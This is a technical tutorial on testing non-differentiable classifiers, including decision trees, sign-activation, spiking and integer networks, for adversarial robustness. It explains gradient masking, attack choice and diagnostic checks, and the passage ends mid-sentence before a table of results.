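# Testing Non-Differentiable Models for Adversarial Robustness Without Being Misled by Gradient Masking

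## What robustness means, and what a gradient attack needs

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, files or table rows, into a fixed set of classes. Its adversarial robustness is its ability to keep choosing the right class when someone slightly alters the input to make it fail. Many classifiers have very little robustness of this kind. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the earliest known attacks to 1988 and to work on linear spam filters in 2004. The field took its present shape around 2013, when two groups independently found that an attacker can construct such alterations by following a gradient. The gradient is the list of derivatives, one per input feature, that gives how fast the model's error grows when that feature changes.

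Most robustness tests still follow gradients, but some models have no useful gradients. A decision tree compares one feature with a threshold at each split, so its output changes in jumps. In a network with sign activations, each activation outputs only +1 or −1. The standard attack fails on such models whether or not they are robust, so an evaluator who looks only at the failure can easily conclude that a weak model is robust.

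### Adversarial examples, budgets and robust accuracy

Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term "adversarial example", noted that the research community has no standard definition of it and that usage has shifted over time. His own preference was for inputs that an attacker has deliberately designed to make a model err. For measurement a narrower definition works better, one that leaves intention out. Write f for the classifier, x for an input and y for its true class. An adversarial example is an altered input x + δ that meets two conditions:

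f(x + δ) ≠ y  and  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change. Under the L∞ norm, the size is the largest change to any one feature; under L2, it is the Euclidean distance between the original input and the changed one. For CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budgets are 8/255 in L∞ (eight steps on a screen's 255-step brightness scale) and 0.5 in L2. Researchers chose them on the assumption that changes this small do not alter the true class. That assumption does not hold for every kind of data. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that for yes-or-no features it may be more natural to count how many features changed, and that an attacker disguising malware may change any amount as long as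 the program still works.

The budget is part of the threat model, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). The attacker's knowledge can range from every weight in the model to only the labels it returns. Carlini and colleagues insist on a threat model because a robustness claim without one is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. They also apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that the defender must assume the attacker knows how the system works. A robustness figure for a sign network therefore cannot rely on the attacker being unaware that the network uses the sign function.

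Two quantities summarise how a model fares. The minimum distortion of an input is the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify it:

ρ(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : f(x + δ) ≠ y }

An input that the model already gets wrong has ρ(x) = 0. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change within the budget, which is the same as the share whose minimum distortion exceeds the budget:

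RA(ε) = share of test inputs with ρ(x) > ε

At ε = 0 this is ordinary accuracy, and it can only fall as ε grows.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers 186 models trained on adversarial examples, all from the public leaderboard RobustBench. The most robust of them on CIFAR-10, under L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% of images under attack. So an attack makes even this model misclassify about 18 more images in every hundred. The defence also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, where the best ordinary model reaches 99.5%.

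The 75.28% is the accuracy that remained after a particular set of attacks, not RA(ε) itself. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. In practice, evaluators search for adversarial examples and count the inputs for which they find none.

### How FGSM and PGD search

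Attackers guide their search with the loss L, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. A common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. The attacker tries to find the change δ within the budget that raises L the most.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in one step by treating the loss as if it were linear near x. For a linear function under an L∞ budget the best move is obvious: shift every feature by the full ε, upwards where its derivative is positive and downwards where it is negative. This is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

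x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. FGSM is crude but needs little computation, and it works very well against undefended models. With ε = 0.1, it raised a convolutional network's error on preprocessed CIFAR-10 images to 87.15%.

Real networks are only roughly linear, so a direction that is right at x may be wrong a little further on. Projected gradient descent (PGD) corrects for this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the following L∞ form standard.

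1. Start at x, or at a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every feature by a small step α in the direction of the sign of its derivative.
4. Project: if any feature now lies more than ε from its original value, set it back to the limit.
5. Go back to the second step, for a fixed number of rounds, and then perhaps begin again from another random start.

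In one line, with Π for the projection:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

Mądry and colleagues had good reasons for trusting this procedure. On networks for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attack using only gradients will not find much better maxima than PGD. But the evidence came from ordinary networks with informative gradients, and the conjecture covers only attacks that use gradients, so neither is a reason to trust PGD where the gradient is zero.

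Where the gradient is zero, its sign is also zero, so the third step adds nothing. The point already lies within the budget, so the projection doesn't move it either, and xₜ₊₁ = xₜ however many rounds the attack runs. A random start changes only where the attack gets stuck. The attack then amounts to adding one draw of random noise, which is a weak attack because, as Goodfellow and colleagues observe, zero-mean noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed direction, including the one that would do harm.

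### A hundred grey pixels

A small case makes the failure easy to check by hand. Take a picture of 100 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and let all of them be mid-grey, 0.5. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and outputs the sign of the total. Every weight is +1 or −1; say 52 are +1 and 48 are −1. The total, or score, is then

s(x) = 52 × 0.5 − 48 × 0.5 = 2

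The output is +1, which is the correct class, and the input has a margin of 2 before the answer flips.

By the chain rule, the derivative of any loss with respect to pixel i has the derivative of the sign function as a factor. The sign function's derivative is zero at every score except 0, where it does not exist. The gradient at the grey picture is therefore 100 zeros, so PGD started there does not move at any budget, and an evaluator who ran it would record full robustness.

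Random starts would hardly ever change the record. With ε = 0.03, independent uniform noise on each pixel typically moves the score by about 0.17. The noise would have to move the score by 2 to flip the answer, and by Hoeffding's inequality the chance of that is below one in four billion.

An attacker can lower the score by darkening the 52 pixels with weight +1 and brightening the 48 with weight −1. Changing one pixel by 0.02 lowers the score by 0.02, so changing all 100 lowers it by 2, to 0, which is exactly on the boundary. If each pixel changes by 0.03 instead, the score is −1 and the classifier gives the wrong answer. The pixels are then at 0.47 and 0.53, a change smaller than the customary 8/255. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, in general, if n weights have average size m, a change of ε per feature can shift the score by ε·m·n. The shift grows with the number of features, even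 though no single feature changes by more than ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with weights of ±1 and the same margin of 2, the necessary change per value would be about 0.00065, a sixth of one brightness step.

If we replace the sign function with a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), we can read the result as the probability of class +1. The classifier answers +1 when this probability exceeds one half, which happens exactly when s is positive. At the grey picture the probability is 0.88. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss is now about 0.12 in size for every pixel, with a sign opposite to the pixel's weight, and FGSM needs only these signs. One step with ε = 0.03 lowers the score to −1 and the probability to 0.27. For a model of this form (logistic regression), FGSM gives exactly the most damaging change the L∞ budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same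 effect on real data, where FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a logistic regression classifying handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

The threshold classifier and the sigmoid classifier assign the same class to every possible picture. Their decision regions, the sets of inputs assigned to each class, are therefore identical, and so are their adversarial examples, their minimum distortion of 0.02 and their robust accuracy at every budget. Robustness is a property of the decision regions, and the definitions of ρ and RA involve no derivatives. The derivative affects only how easily gradient-based attacks can reach the edge of a region.

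### What a failed attack is worth

When an attack succeeds, it produces an input that anybody can feed to the model to confirm the error. When it fails, it produces nothing. Inputs that the attack breaks are therefore certainly not robust, whereas those that survive may or may not be, and the share of survivors is an upper bound on robust accuracy. A lower bound has to come from a certificate, a proof that no change within the budget alters the prediction for a given input. Together:

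share correct and certified ≤ RA(ε) ≤ share correct after the attack

If certificates prove that 20% of the test inputs are robust and the attack fails on 60%, the true share of robust inputs may lie anywhere from 20% to 60%. Only a better proof or a better attack can narrow this range.

The grey picture shows how uninformative the upper bound can be on its own. At ε = 0.01, no attacker can lower the score by more than 1, so the answer cannot flip. This arithmetic certifies that the model is robust at that budget. At ε = 0.03 the model is not robust, but PGD returns the same result at both budgets because it never moves from its starting point.

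Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave the discrepancy a name. They call a model's true worst-case loss its adversarial risk, and the difference between that and the loss a given attack manages to reach is the model's "obscurity" to that attack. Nobody can compute obscurity directly, but a stronger attack shows that it is at least so much. They re-tested published defences with attacks that estimate a direction by trial instead of taking derivatives:

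| Defence | Accuracy under the original kind of attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend, which cleans the image first (CIFAR-10) | 75% | below 10% |
| High-level guided denoiser (ImageNet) | 75% | 0% |
| Non-differentiable image transformations (ImageNet) | 15% | 0% |
| Adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 47% | slightly below 47% |

The result for adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples, barely changed. This makes a large hidden gap less likely, but it does not certify the 47%.

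Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) remark in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack refutes a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can work. Because each success is conclusive by itself, an evaluator who runs several attacks should count an input as broken if any of them breaks it. Pooling the results this way gives the tightest upper bound on robust accuracy that those attacks can provide.

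Croce and colleagues note that certificates often greatly understate a model's robustness, especially when the model was not trained for certification. Carlini and colleagues add that a proof about one set of test inputs does not cover any other input. For some tree ensembles and small networks, exact verification can make the upper and lower bounds on robustness equal.

### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

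*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term gradient masking for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Its example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, so its output is constant almost everywhere. The term now covers any case where adversarial examples exist but the gradient an attack follows is zero, missing or misleading. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) explains the problem with a thought experiment in which an image classifier is switched from outputting probabilities to outputting only the most likely class. The gradient vanishes, but the model still misclassifies the same images as before, and the attacker only has less information for finding them.

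Smooth functions can also mask gradients. If the sigmoid of the grey-pixel classifier is made fifty times steeper, its value at the grey picture is σ(100), which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. The gradient computed from that value is exactly zero, even though the function is mathematically smooth. Training can also cause masking. Papernot and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15 and attacked it with a budget of 0.3. Examples computed from the network's own gradient fooled it 10.12% of the time, while examples computed on a separate imitation of the network fooled it 38.54% of the time. When they trained with a budget of 0.3 instead, the two rates were 0.91% and 1.31%. The direct attack's low success rate therefore overstated the first network's robustness but was roughly right for the second.

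Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" for the narrower case in which masking follows from how somebody designed a defence. They distinguish three kinds.

- Shattered gradients are nonexistent or incorrect, because the model contains a non-differentiable operation or is numerically unstable. One defence turned each pixel value into a row of on-off switches, so that 0.66 became 1111110000, and a small change to the pixel usually flips no switch.
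- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run, because the defence randomises the network or its input, for instance by resizing and padding each image at random. A gradient from a single run is then a poor guide to the average behaviour.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in very long computations, such as a defence that passes the image through many rounds of cleaning before classifying it. The derivative of the whole chain shrinks towards zero or blows up.

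Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all of which were said to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on one of these effects, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one in part. Their main tool against shattered gradients was BPDA, which uses the true model in the forward pass and a differentiable approximation in the backward pass.

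Tree ensembles and sign networks have shattered gradients in this sense. The flatness is inherent to these model families and is usually not intended as a defence. Evaluators can still misread the result. If anything, they are more likely to, because they have less reason to suspect gradient masking in a model that was not built as a defence.

### Attacks that use other information

PGD is only one way to look for adversarial examples. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) sorts attacks by the information each one uses, and the grey-pixel classifier shows why this sorting matters.

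| Attack | What it uses | On the 100-pixel threshold classifier |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's internals, including its weights and any gradient | PGD never moves, but an attacker who reads the weights can write down the harmful change at once |
| Transfer | Adversarial examples built on another model | Examples built on the sigmoid version work unchanged |
| Score-based | The output scores for inputs of the attacker's choice | The only scores are +1 and −1, so small trial changes show no difference |
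| Decision-based | Only the chosen label | A search can start from any misclassified picture and work back along the boundary towards the original |

White-box access does not guarantee that a gradient-following attack will work. Here, full knowledge of the model is enough to defeat it with one line of arithmetic, but the standard white-box algorithm makes no progress. Score-based attacks can fail for the same reason, because they usually estimate a gradient from differences between scores, and those differences are zero where the output is flat. Brendel and colleagues argued for decision-based attacks partly because an attack that needs only the final label is unaffected when the gradient disappears. However, these attacks require a large number of queries.

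Evaluators still have to choose among these, because no standard test yet makes the choice unnecessary. RobustBench scores its entries with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of three gradient attacks and one query attack. Croce and colleagues, who wrote the benchmark's rules, excluded models whose gradients are generally zero. They wrote that query attacks do not perform as well as gradient attacks, and that methods like BPDA are hard to standardise because they must be adapted to each model. They added that they knew of no defence that achieved competitive robustness solely by having zero gradients over large parts of the input space.

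## First step: find out what blocks the gradient

When PGD makes no progress on a model, the evaluator first needs to know why, because the reason decides which attack to use instead. People who say that a model "has no gradients" may mean any of three things:

- The training used no gradients. A search procedure found the weights by trying changes and keeping those that helped.
- The finished model's function has no useful derivative with respect to its input, like the threshold classifier for the grey picture.
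- The evaluator's software returns no derivative, whether or not the function has one.

A special attack is necessary only if the function is flat. PGD works on any smooth model, regardless of how it was trained, and a few lines of code usually fix a software problem.

### Training, function and software

A linear classifier trained without gradients can still be easy to attack with them. One example is a classifier trained to minimise the 01 loss, which is the number of misclassified training examples. This loss changes only in jumps, which rules out training by backpropagation. Xue (2021), in *Gradient free sign activation zero one loss neural networks*, therefore searched for the weights a few coordinates at a time. The result is still an ordinary weight vector w with a threshold w₀. Its score wᵀx + w₀ has the derivative w at every input, which FGSM can use directly. The attacker can choose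 a smooth loss because the training loss is not part of the finished model.

The same holds for much larger models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies, a search method explained below, to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. Fine-tuning changes a network's weights but not its operations, so a differentiable network stays differentiable.

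Gradient training can also produce a flat function. Binarised networks restrict their weights and activations to +1 and −1 to save computation. *Towards adversarial robustness with 01 loss neural networks* (Xue, Xie and Roshan, 2020) points out that these networks are trained by gradient descent with an approximation of the sign function, but the finished network is still flat. Gradient-boosted trees are another example. The gradient in their name is the derivative of the loss with respect to the ensemble's output, which the training procedure uses to fit the next tree.

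Software can fail to return the derivative of a smooth function. In an example from TensorFlow's *Introduction to gradients and automatic differentiation*, y = x·x has a derivative of 20 at x = 10, but the library returns None if x is an integer variable. It also returns None if part of the calculation runs in another library, or if the code doesn't tell it to track the input. An attack needs the gradient with respect to the input, but TensorFlow tracks only trainable weights by default. PyTorch, another neural network library, has an inference mode that turns off gradient tracking, and its *Autograd mechanics* guide suggests trying this mode for model evaluation. An evaluator who reuses ordinary evaluation code may therefore have turned off the gradient tracking that the attack needs.

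The value the library returns helps tell these cases apart, provided the attack code does not silently turn errors and missing values into zeros.

- None, or an error, means that the library has no recorded path from the input to the loss. The cause may be a setting or a data type, but it may also be the model. If a program chooses between two results with an if-statement on x, as a decision tree does, TensorFlow returns None for x in either branch.
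- Zeros mean that a path exists but some operation on it is flat, or so steep that rounding has made it flat.
- NaN ("not a number") usually means that some operation is undefined at this input, such as the square root of a negative number.
- Ordinary non-zero numbers do not prove that the function has a derivative. The builder of a binarised network has usually attached an approximate derivative to the sign function for training, and the library will return that approximation to an attacker too.

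The evaluator can find the operation responsible by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to intermediate values, starting at the loss and working back one layer at a time. When the gradient is first zero or missing, the operation just passed is the one that blocks it.

### How each family computes its prediction

In a decision tree, threshold comparisons send each input to a leaf, which holds the prediction. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2019) describes the inputs that reach a given leaf as a box, with one interval per feature. For example, a box might contain every input with feature 1 between 0.2 and 0.5 and feature 2 above 0.7, whatever the other features are. The prediction is constant inside the box, so the derivative is zero there, and the derivative does not exist at a face where the prediction jumps. Random forests and boosted ensembles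 add up one leaf value per tree. Where boxes from different trees overlap, they form a smaller box, and the total is constant inside it. With hundreds of trees, however, the total can take many values, so an attacker who sees the scores can learn something from them by taking steps long enough to cross thresholds.

In a nearest-neighbour classifier, only the last step is flat. The classifier computes the distance from the input to every stored training example, and these distances have usable derivatives. It then picks the closest example and copies its label. An attacker can skip this last step and move the input towards a stored example of another class. If the classifier uses a single neighbour, the attacker can also compute the minimum distortion exactly. The inputs for which a given stored example is the closest form a region with flat sides, and finding the nearest point of such a region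 is a standard convex optimisation problem. The attacker solves it once for each stored example of a wrong class and takes the smallest distance.

Binarised networks and sign-activation networks both pass their hidden values through the sign function. The grey-pixel classifier, with its weights of ±1, is in effect a binarised network with one neuron. The sign-activation network of Xue and colleagues has real-valued weights instead and computes

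f(x) = sign( wᵀ sign(Wᵀx + W₀) + w₀ )

The inner sign function turns the image into a row of +1s and −1s, one for each hidden node, and the output depends only on that row. Xue and colleagues used 20 hidden nodes, which allows 2²⁰ rows, or about a million. Each row corresponds to a set of linear inequalities on x, so an evaluator could find the exact minimum L∞ distortion for one such network by solving about a million linear programs. But their classifier is a majority vote of 100 networks with 2,000 hidden nodes in total, which is too many for this brute-force method.

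Spiking networks also process their input over time. The common leaky integrate-and-fire neuron adds its input to a running total that leaks away a little at each step. When the total reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and resets. Suppose the neuron keeps 90% of its total from step to step, the threshold is 1 and the input is a constant 0.3. The total goes 0.3, 0.57, 0.813, 1.03, and the neuron fires at the fourth step. With an input of 0.295 it still fires at the fourth step. With 0.29 the total reaches only 0.997 at that step, so the neuron fires one step later. A small change to the input therefore has no effect on the neuron's output unless it shifts a spike. Some spiking networks also turn brightness into random spike trains, so an attacker faces stochastic gradients as well as shattered ones.

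### Integer networks

Low-precision integer networks use a small set of integers in place of real numbers. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows et al., 2025) introduces an extreme case, a language model called EGG that uses only integers for both training and inference. Each matrix multiplication multiplies a row of n 8-bit integers by a matrix of 8-bit integers, divides by 16√n and clips the result to between −127 and 127. EGG has no activation functions because the clipping already makes it nonlinear.

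In a layer with 256 inputs, the divisor is 256. If one input with a weight of 16 changes by 1, the sum before division changes by 16, which is usually too little to change the output. If all 256 inputs have weights of that size and each changes by 1 in the harmful direction, the sum changes by 4,096 and the output by 16. The function is a staircase with many small steps, and a floating-point copy without the rounding would show its overall slope. A sign function has only one step, so a smooth copy of it is a much cruder approximation. Clipping is harder to get around, because a value far above 127 is still clipped to 127 after a small change.

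Integer weights alone do not make the gradient with respect to the input zero, because the weights stay constant when the input changes. If a model stores its weights as integers but computes its activations in floating point, the evaluator only has to convert the weights to floating point. The conversion is needed because PyTorch computes gradients only for floating-point and complex numbers.

EGG also predicts text character by character. Characters have no derivative and no natural L∞ distance, so a threat model for EGG would have to limit how many characters the attacker can change, or use a similar constraint.

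### How training works without gradients

Xue and colleagues trained their sign networks by coordinate search, on two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. It goes as follows.

1. Start from random weights.
2. Draw a random 75% of the training images of each class.
3. Take the output node, and after it one randomly chosen hidden node. Pick 128 of the node's weights at random and change each in turn by 0.17.
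4. For each change, find the threshold that gives the fewest errors, by sorting the node's weighted sums and trying the midpoints between neighbours.
5. Keep the best change if it also lowers the error count on the full training set, and go back to the second step.

They ran 1,000 rounds of this search from each of 100 random starts to produce the 100 networks for the vote. For the dissertation, Xue also ran the search with cross-entropy instead of the 01 loss.

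Evolution strategies change all the weights at once. Write μ for the vector of weights and F(μ) for the fitness, a number that is higher when the model does better on the training data. In each round the method draws N random vectors v₁, …, v_N from a standard normal distribution, measures the fitness of the model with weights μ + σvᵢ for each of them, and updates

μ ← μ + (α / σN) · Σ F(μ + σvᵢ) · vᵢ

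Here σ is the size of the noise and α the step size. Directions that raised the fitness get more weight in the sum, so μ moves towards them. The formula estimates the gradient of the average fitness over random draws around μ, and that average is smooth even where F is not. For example, a model with a single weight might have a fitness of 1 if the weight is positive and 0 otherwise. At μ = −1 the fitness is flat, but with σ = 1 about 16% of the draws land above zero. This share rises at a rate of 0.24 per unit of μ, so the update points towards positive weights.

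The smoothing applies to the weights, and only during training. The finished model uses μ without noise, so its operations alone determine how flat or smooth its output is with respect to the input. An attacker can apply the same formula to the input, as some query attacks do.

Sarkar and colleagues also proved that as the number of weights d grows, the expected update converges to the ordinary gradient, provided that σ shrinks faster than 1/√d and the fitness is smooth near the current weights. Under these conditions, evolution strategies move a differentiable network's weights much as gradient descent would, so there is little reason to expect a more robust model. Where the fitness is flat, the ordinary gradient is zero, so the noise has to be large enough to carry weights across the steps. Le (2026), in *Training Non-Differentiable Networks via Optimal Transport*, measured the effect of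 probe size on an 8-bit network. Probes of size 10⁻⁵ left the loss unchanged in 99.5% of pairs, compared with 1.6% for a smooth network. At 10⁻³, the 8-bit network's share fell to 0.04%. Le changed weights, but an evaluator can make the same comparison with inputs to see how wide the flat steps are.

Using the method on large networks took too many computing resources, because every member of the population needs its own copy of the noise. Sarkar and colleagues built each noise matrix from two thin ones, which made training billion-parameter models about a hundred times faster. With a population of 1,048,576, they trained an EGG model of about 4.9 million weights to a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte. A Transformer (the standard language-model design) of the same depth and width, which they trained by backpropagation with the same batch size, reached 3.58. The EGG run took around 180 times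 as many GPU-hours.

*EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) continues work on the method. Le used a related search to train spiking networks with hard thresholds to 93.0% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 79.6% for the best earlier gradient-free method. A network with 4.2 million parameters trained from scratch in the same way stayed near chance accuracy.

### Adversarial tests of such models

As of December 2026, a literature search found no adversarial tests of EGG or any other network trained with evolution strategies, so their robustness is unknown. The closest results are for rather different models.

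*Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches* (2022) tests CIFAR-10 networks whose architecture (the number and arrangement of layers) came from an evolutionary search. Under attack, their accuracy usually fell to zero or close to it, as it does for networks that people design. *NERO-Net* (2026) describes a search for architectures that are robust from the start. In both papers, the weights still come from standard training.

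Feedback alignment trains a network by sending error signals back through a separate set of weights instead of the network's own. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks without Weight Transport* (2019) reports that networks trained this way were 98% accurate under attack on handwritten digits, against 0.03% for networks trained by backpropagation. All three attacks behind these figures follow gradients. The network's prediction is an ordinary differentiable function, and its true input gradient runs through the network's own weights. If the attacks used the feedback weights instead, they followed the wrong gradient, and the 98% would be an artifact of the software. That error would also explain why the adversarial examples did not transfer between networks, as the paper reports.

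### Which attack to try first

The table gives a starting point for each family. Entries that list PGD with a substitute derivative refer to BPDA. For spiking networks, the substitute is usually called a surrogate gradient.

| Family | What blocks the gradient | First attack to try | Is an exact answer feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | Threshold comparisons | Move to the nearest box with a wrong label | Yes, in time proportional to the size of the tree |
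| Random forest or boosted ensemble | Threshold comparisons in every tree | Decision-based query attack | Often for small ensembles or few features; NP-complete in general |
| Nearest neighbour | The choice of the closest example | Move towards stored examples of other classes | Yes for one neighbour; the cost grows quickly with more |
| Binarised network | Sign activations | PGD with a substitute derivative | Only for small networks |
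| Sign-activation network with real weights | Sign activations | PGD with a substitute derivative, then a transfer attack | For about 20 hidden nodes, yes; for a large vote, not by enumeration |
| Spiking network | Firing thresholds, sometimes random input coding | PGD with a surrogate gradient, averaged over runs if the coding is random | Only for very small networks without randomness |
| Integer network with numerical inputs | Rounding, clipping and integer data types | PGD on a floating-point copy, with every success checked on the integer model | Only for small networks |
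| Integer language model | The same, and inputs made of characters | Query attack that swaps characters | Only if the attacker may change very few characters |
| Smooth network trained by search | Nothing | Ordinary PGD | As for any network of its size |
| Smooth network with missing gradients | Software settings or data types | Repair the code, then ordinary PGD | As for any network of its size |

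## Second step: test whether the attack failed because of masking

The evaluator already knows that a failed gradient attack on a plain decision tree is not evidence of robustness. Masking is harder to recognize in many other models, because the gradient may be zero only for some inputs, or may have ordinary values that don't guide the attack toward an adversarial example. For these models, the evaluator has to compare how the attack behaved with how a working attack would have behaved.

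### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur if a gradient attack is working properly. They had differentiable networks in mind, so we should ask what each result would reveal when the gradient is exactly zero.

- One-step attacks beat iterative attacks. PGD can take the same step as FGSM and then correct it, so it should not do worse. If it does, it has probably got stuck. With a zero gradient neither attack moves, the two tie at the unattacked accuracy, and this sign never appears.
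- Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks. Someone who knows the model's internals can run every black-box attack as well, so extra knowledge should not hurt. With a zero gradient, PGD breaks nothing, and a single black-box success is enough to raise the alarm. But the black-box attack must be one that can cope with a flat output, such as a transfer attack.
- An unlimited budget falls short of 100% success. Without a limit the attacker may replace the picture with one from another class, so an adversarial example certainly exists for every input. With a zero gradient the success rate stays at 0%, which makes this the clearest of the five signs for flat models.
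- Random sampling succeeds where the gradient attack fails. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. With a zero gradient the sign appears only if adversarial examples are common enough for blind guessing to hit one.
- Larger budgets do not help. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one allows, so the success rate should never fall, and it should rise clearly when the budget grows a lot. With a zero gradient it stays at zero throughout.

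The last sign also appears in differentiable models. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes ordinary convolutional networks for voting data whose gradients became exactly zero after training, because the networks were so confident that their outputs rounded to 1 and 0. On another network in the same study, the success of an automatic version of PGD went up and down as the budget grew.

Random starts can hide two of these signs. Suppose an evaluator runs PGD on the grey picture with an unlimited budget, so that each pixel may take any value from 0 to 1, and starts it at a random point. The score of a random picture has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 2.9, so about 24% of random pictures get the wrong class. With 20 restarts, the attack would succeed 99.6% of the time without using a gradient. Its success rate would also rise with the budget, for the same reason. The evaluator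 should run both checks from the original input, with no random start.

### Why random sampling can find nothing

Take the grey picture again with a budget of 0.03. The most promising places to sample are the corners of the budget, where every pixel goes up or down by the full 0.03. Each pixel then shifts the score by +0.03 or −0.03 with equal chance, and the standard deviation of the total shift is

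0.03 × √100 = 0.3

The margin is 2, or 6.7 standard deviations. The class flips only if at least 84 of the 100 pixels happen to change in the harmful direction, which is as likely as getting 84 or more heads in 100 coin tosses, about 1.3 in a trillion. The chance that 100,000 samples contain even one adversarial example is about one in eight million. Yet if every pixel changes in the harmful direction, a change of only 0.02 per pixel is enough to flip the class.

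The gap widens with the size of the input. A directed change shifts the score in proportion to the number of features n, but a random one shifts it only in proportion to √n. The most effective of 100,000 random samples typically lies about 4.3 standard deviations out, so for a classifier of this kind, random sampling begins to succeed at roughly √n/4.3 times the minimum distortion. That is 2.3 times for 100 pixels and 13 times for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. A successful random sample is therefore strong evidence of masking, but finding none is very weak evidence against masking for images, and somewhat stronger evidence for a table with five or ten columns.

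### A masked model that shows none of the signs

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of five signs might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that nevertheless used the list as a sufficient test, and offers a counterexample, Parametric Noise Injection. This defence adds random noise to a network's weights or activations each time it runs, and learns during training how much noise to add. According to the paper that introduced it, it shows none of the five signs.

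Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 100 ImageNet classes, once without noise and once with each of five forms of noise. They attacked each network using PGD with ten steps and five restarts. At a budget of 4/255, the network without noise kept 50.94% accuracy, and one with noise in its weights kept 60.60%. They then repeated the attack with expectation over transformation (EOT), which here averaged the gradient over 25 runs of the random model before each step. The noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the network without noise, so the noise had made it slightly worse. The same reversal happened with all five forms of noise and at both budgets they tried.

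Their figures also suggest why the checklist did not detect it. The noise weakened PGD but did not disable it, and PGD still did better than FGSM, which left the noisy network at 71.24%. The five signs detect attacks that have stopped working, whereas this one was only about 16 points too weak. The checklist will detect a model with an exactly zero gradient if the evaluator tries an unlimited budget from the original input, but it can miss a binarised network that returns an approximate derivative, because the attack then partly works.

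Such checks are still in use. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) presents a defence whose advantage over the baseline stays about the same as the attack gets stronger, and takes this as evidence against obfuscated gradients. However, an attack that is equally weakened at every strength would produce the same pattern. The paper also reports results against AutoAttack, which are better evidence. *Auto-ART* (2026) automates the screening by combining three signals, including the gap between white-box and black-box results. It reports masking in 92% of the configurations it flags. An evaluator would also want to know how many masked models it fails to flag.

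### Debugging the attack

The warning signs suggest that something is wrong, but not how to fix it. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to debug failed attacks. It defines six indicators that an evaluator can compute automatically, each with its own fix.

| Indicator | When it triggers | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is all zeros, or computing it gives an error | BPDA, or a numerically stable loss |
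| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the input alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average the gradient over random draws |
| Silent success | The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a later point that is not one | Keep the best point on the path |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still contributed at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or a larger step size |
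| Transfer failure | The example fools the substitute model but not the target | A better substitute or loss |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | A different loss |

Before attacking the whole test set, the evaluator computes the indicators for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions on a small random subset (ten inputs in the experiments) and applies the fix if even one input triggers an indicator. After the full attack, the evaluator checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure, and repeats the attack on the affected inputs. If the attack still fails and no indicator has been triggered, the evaluator tries an unlimited budget on another small subset.

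For flat models, the order of the checks matters because only the check for unavailable gradients identifies the cause directly. The loss does not change under tiny changes to the input, so the predictions look stable. It also stays constant during the attack, so the test for incomplete optimisation divides zero by zero, and the attack looks converged on a plot.

Pintor and colleagues applied the procedure to published defences, using 100 test inputs for each:

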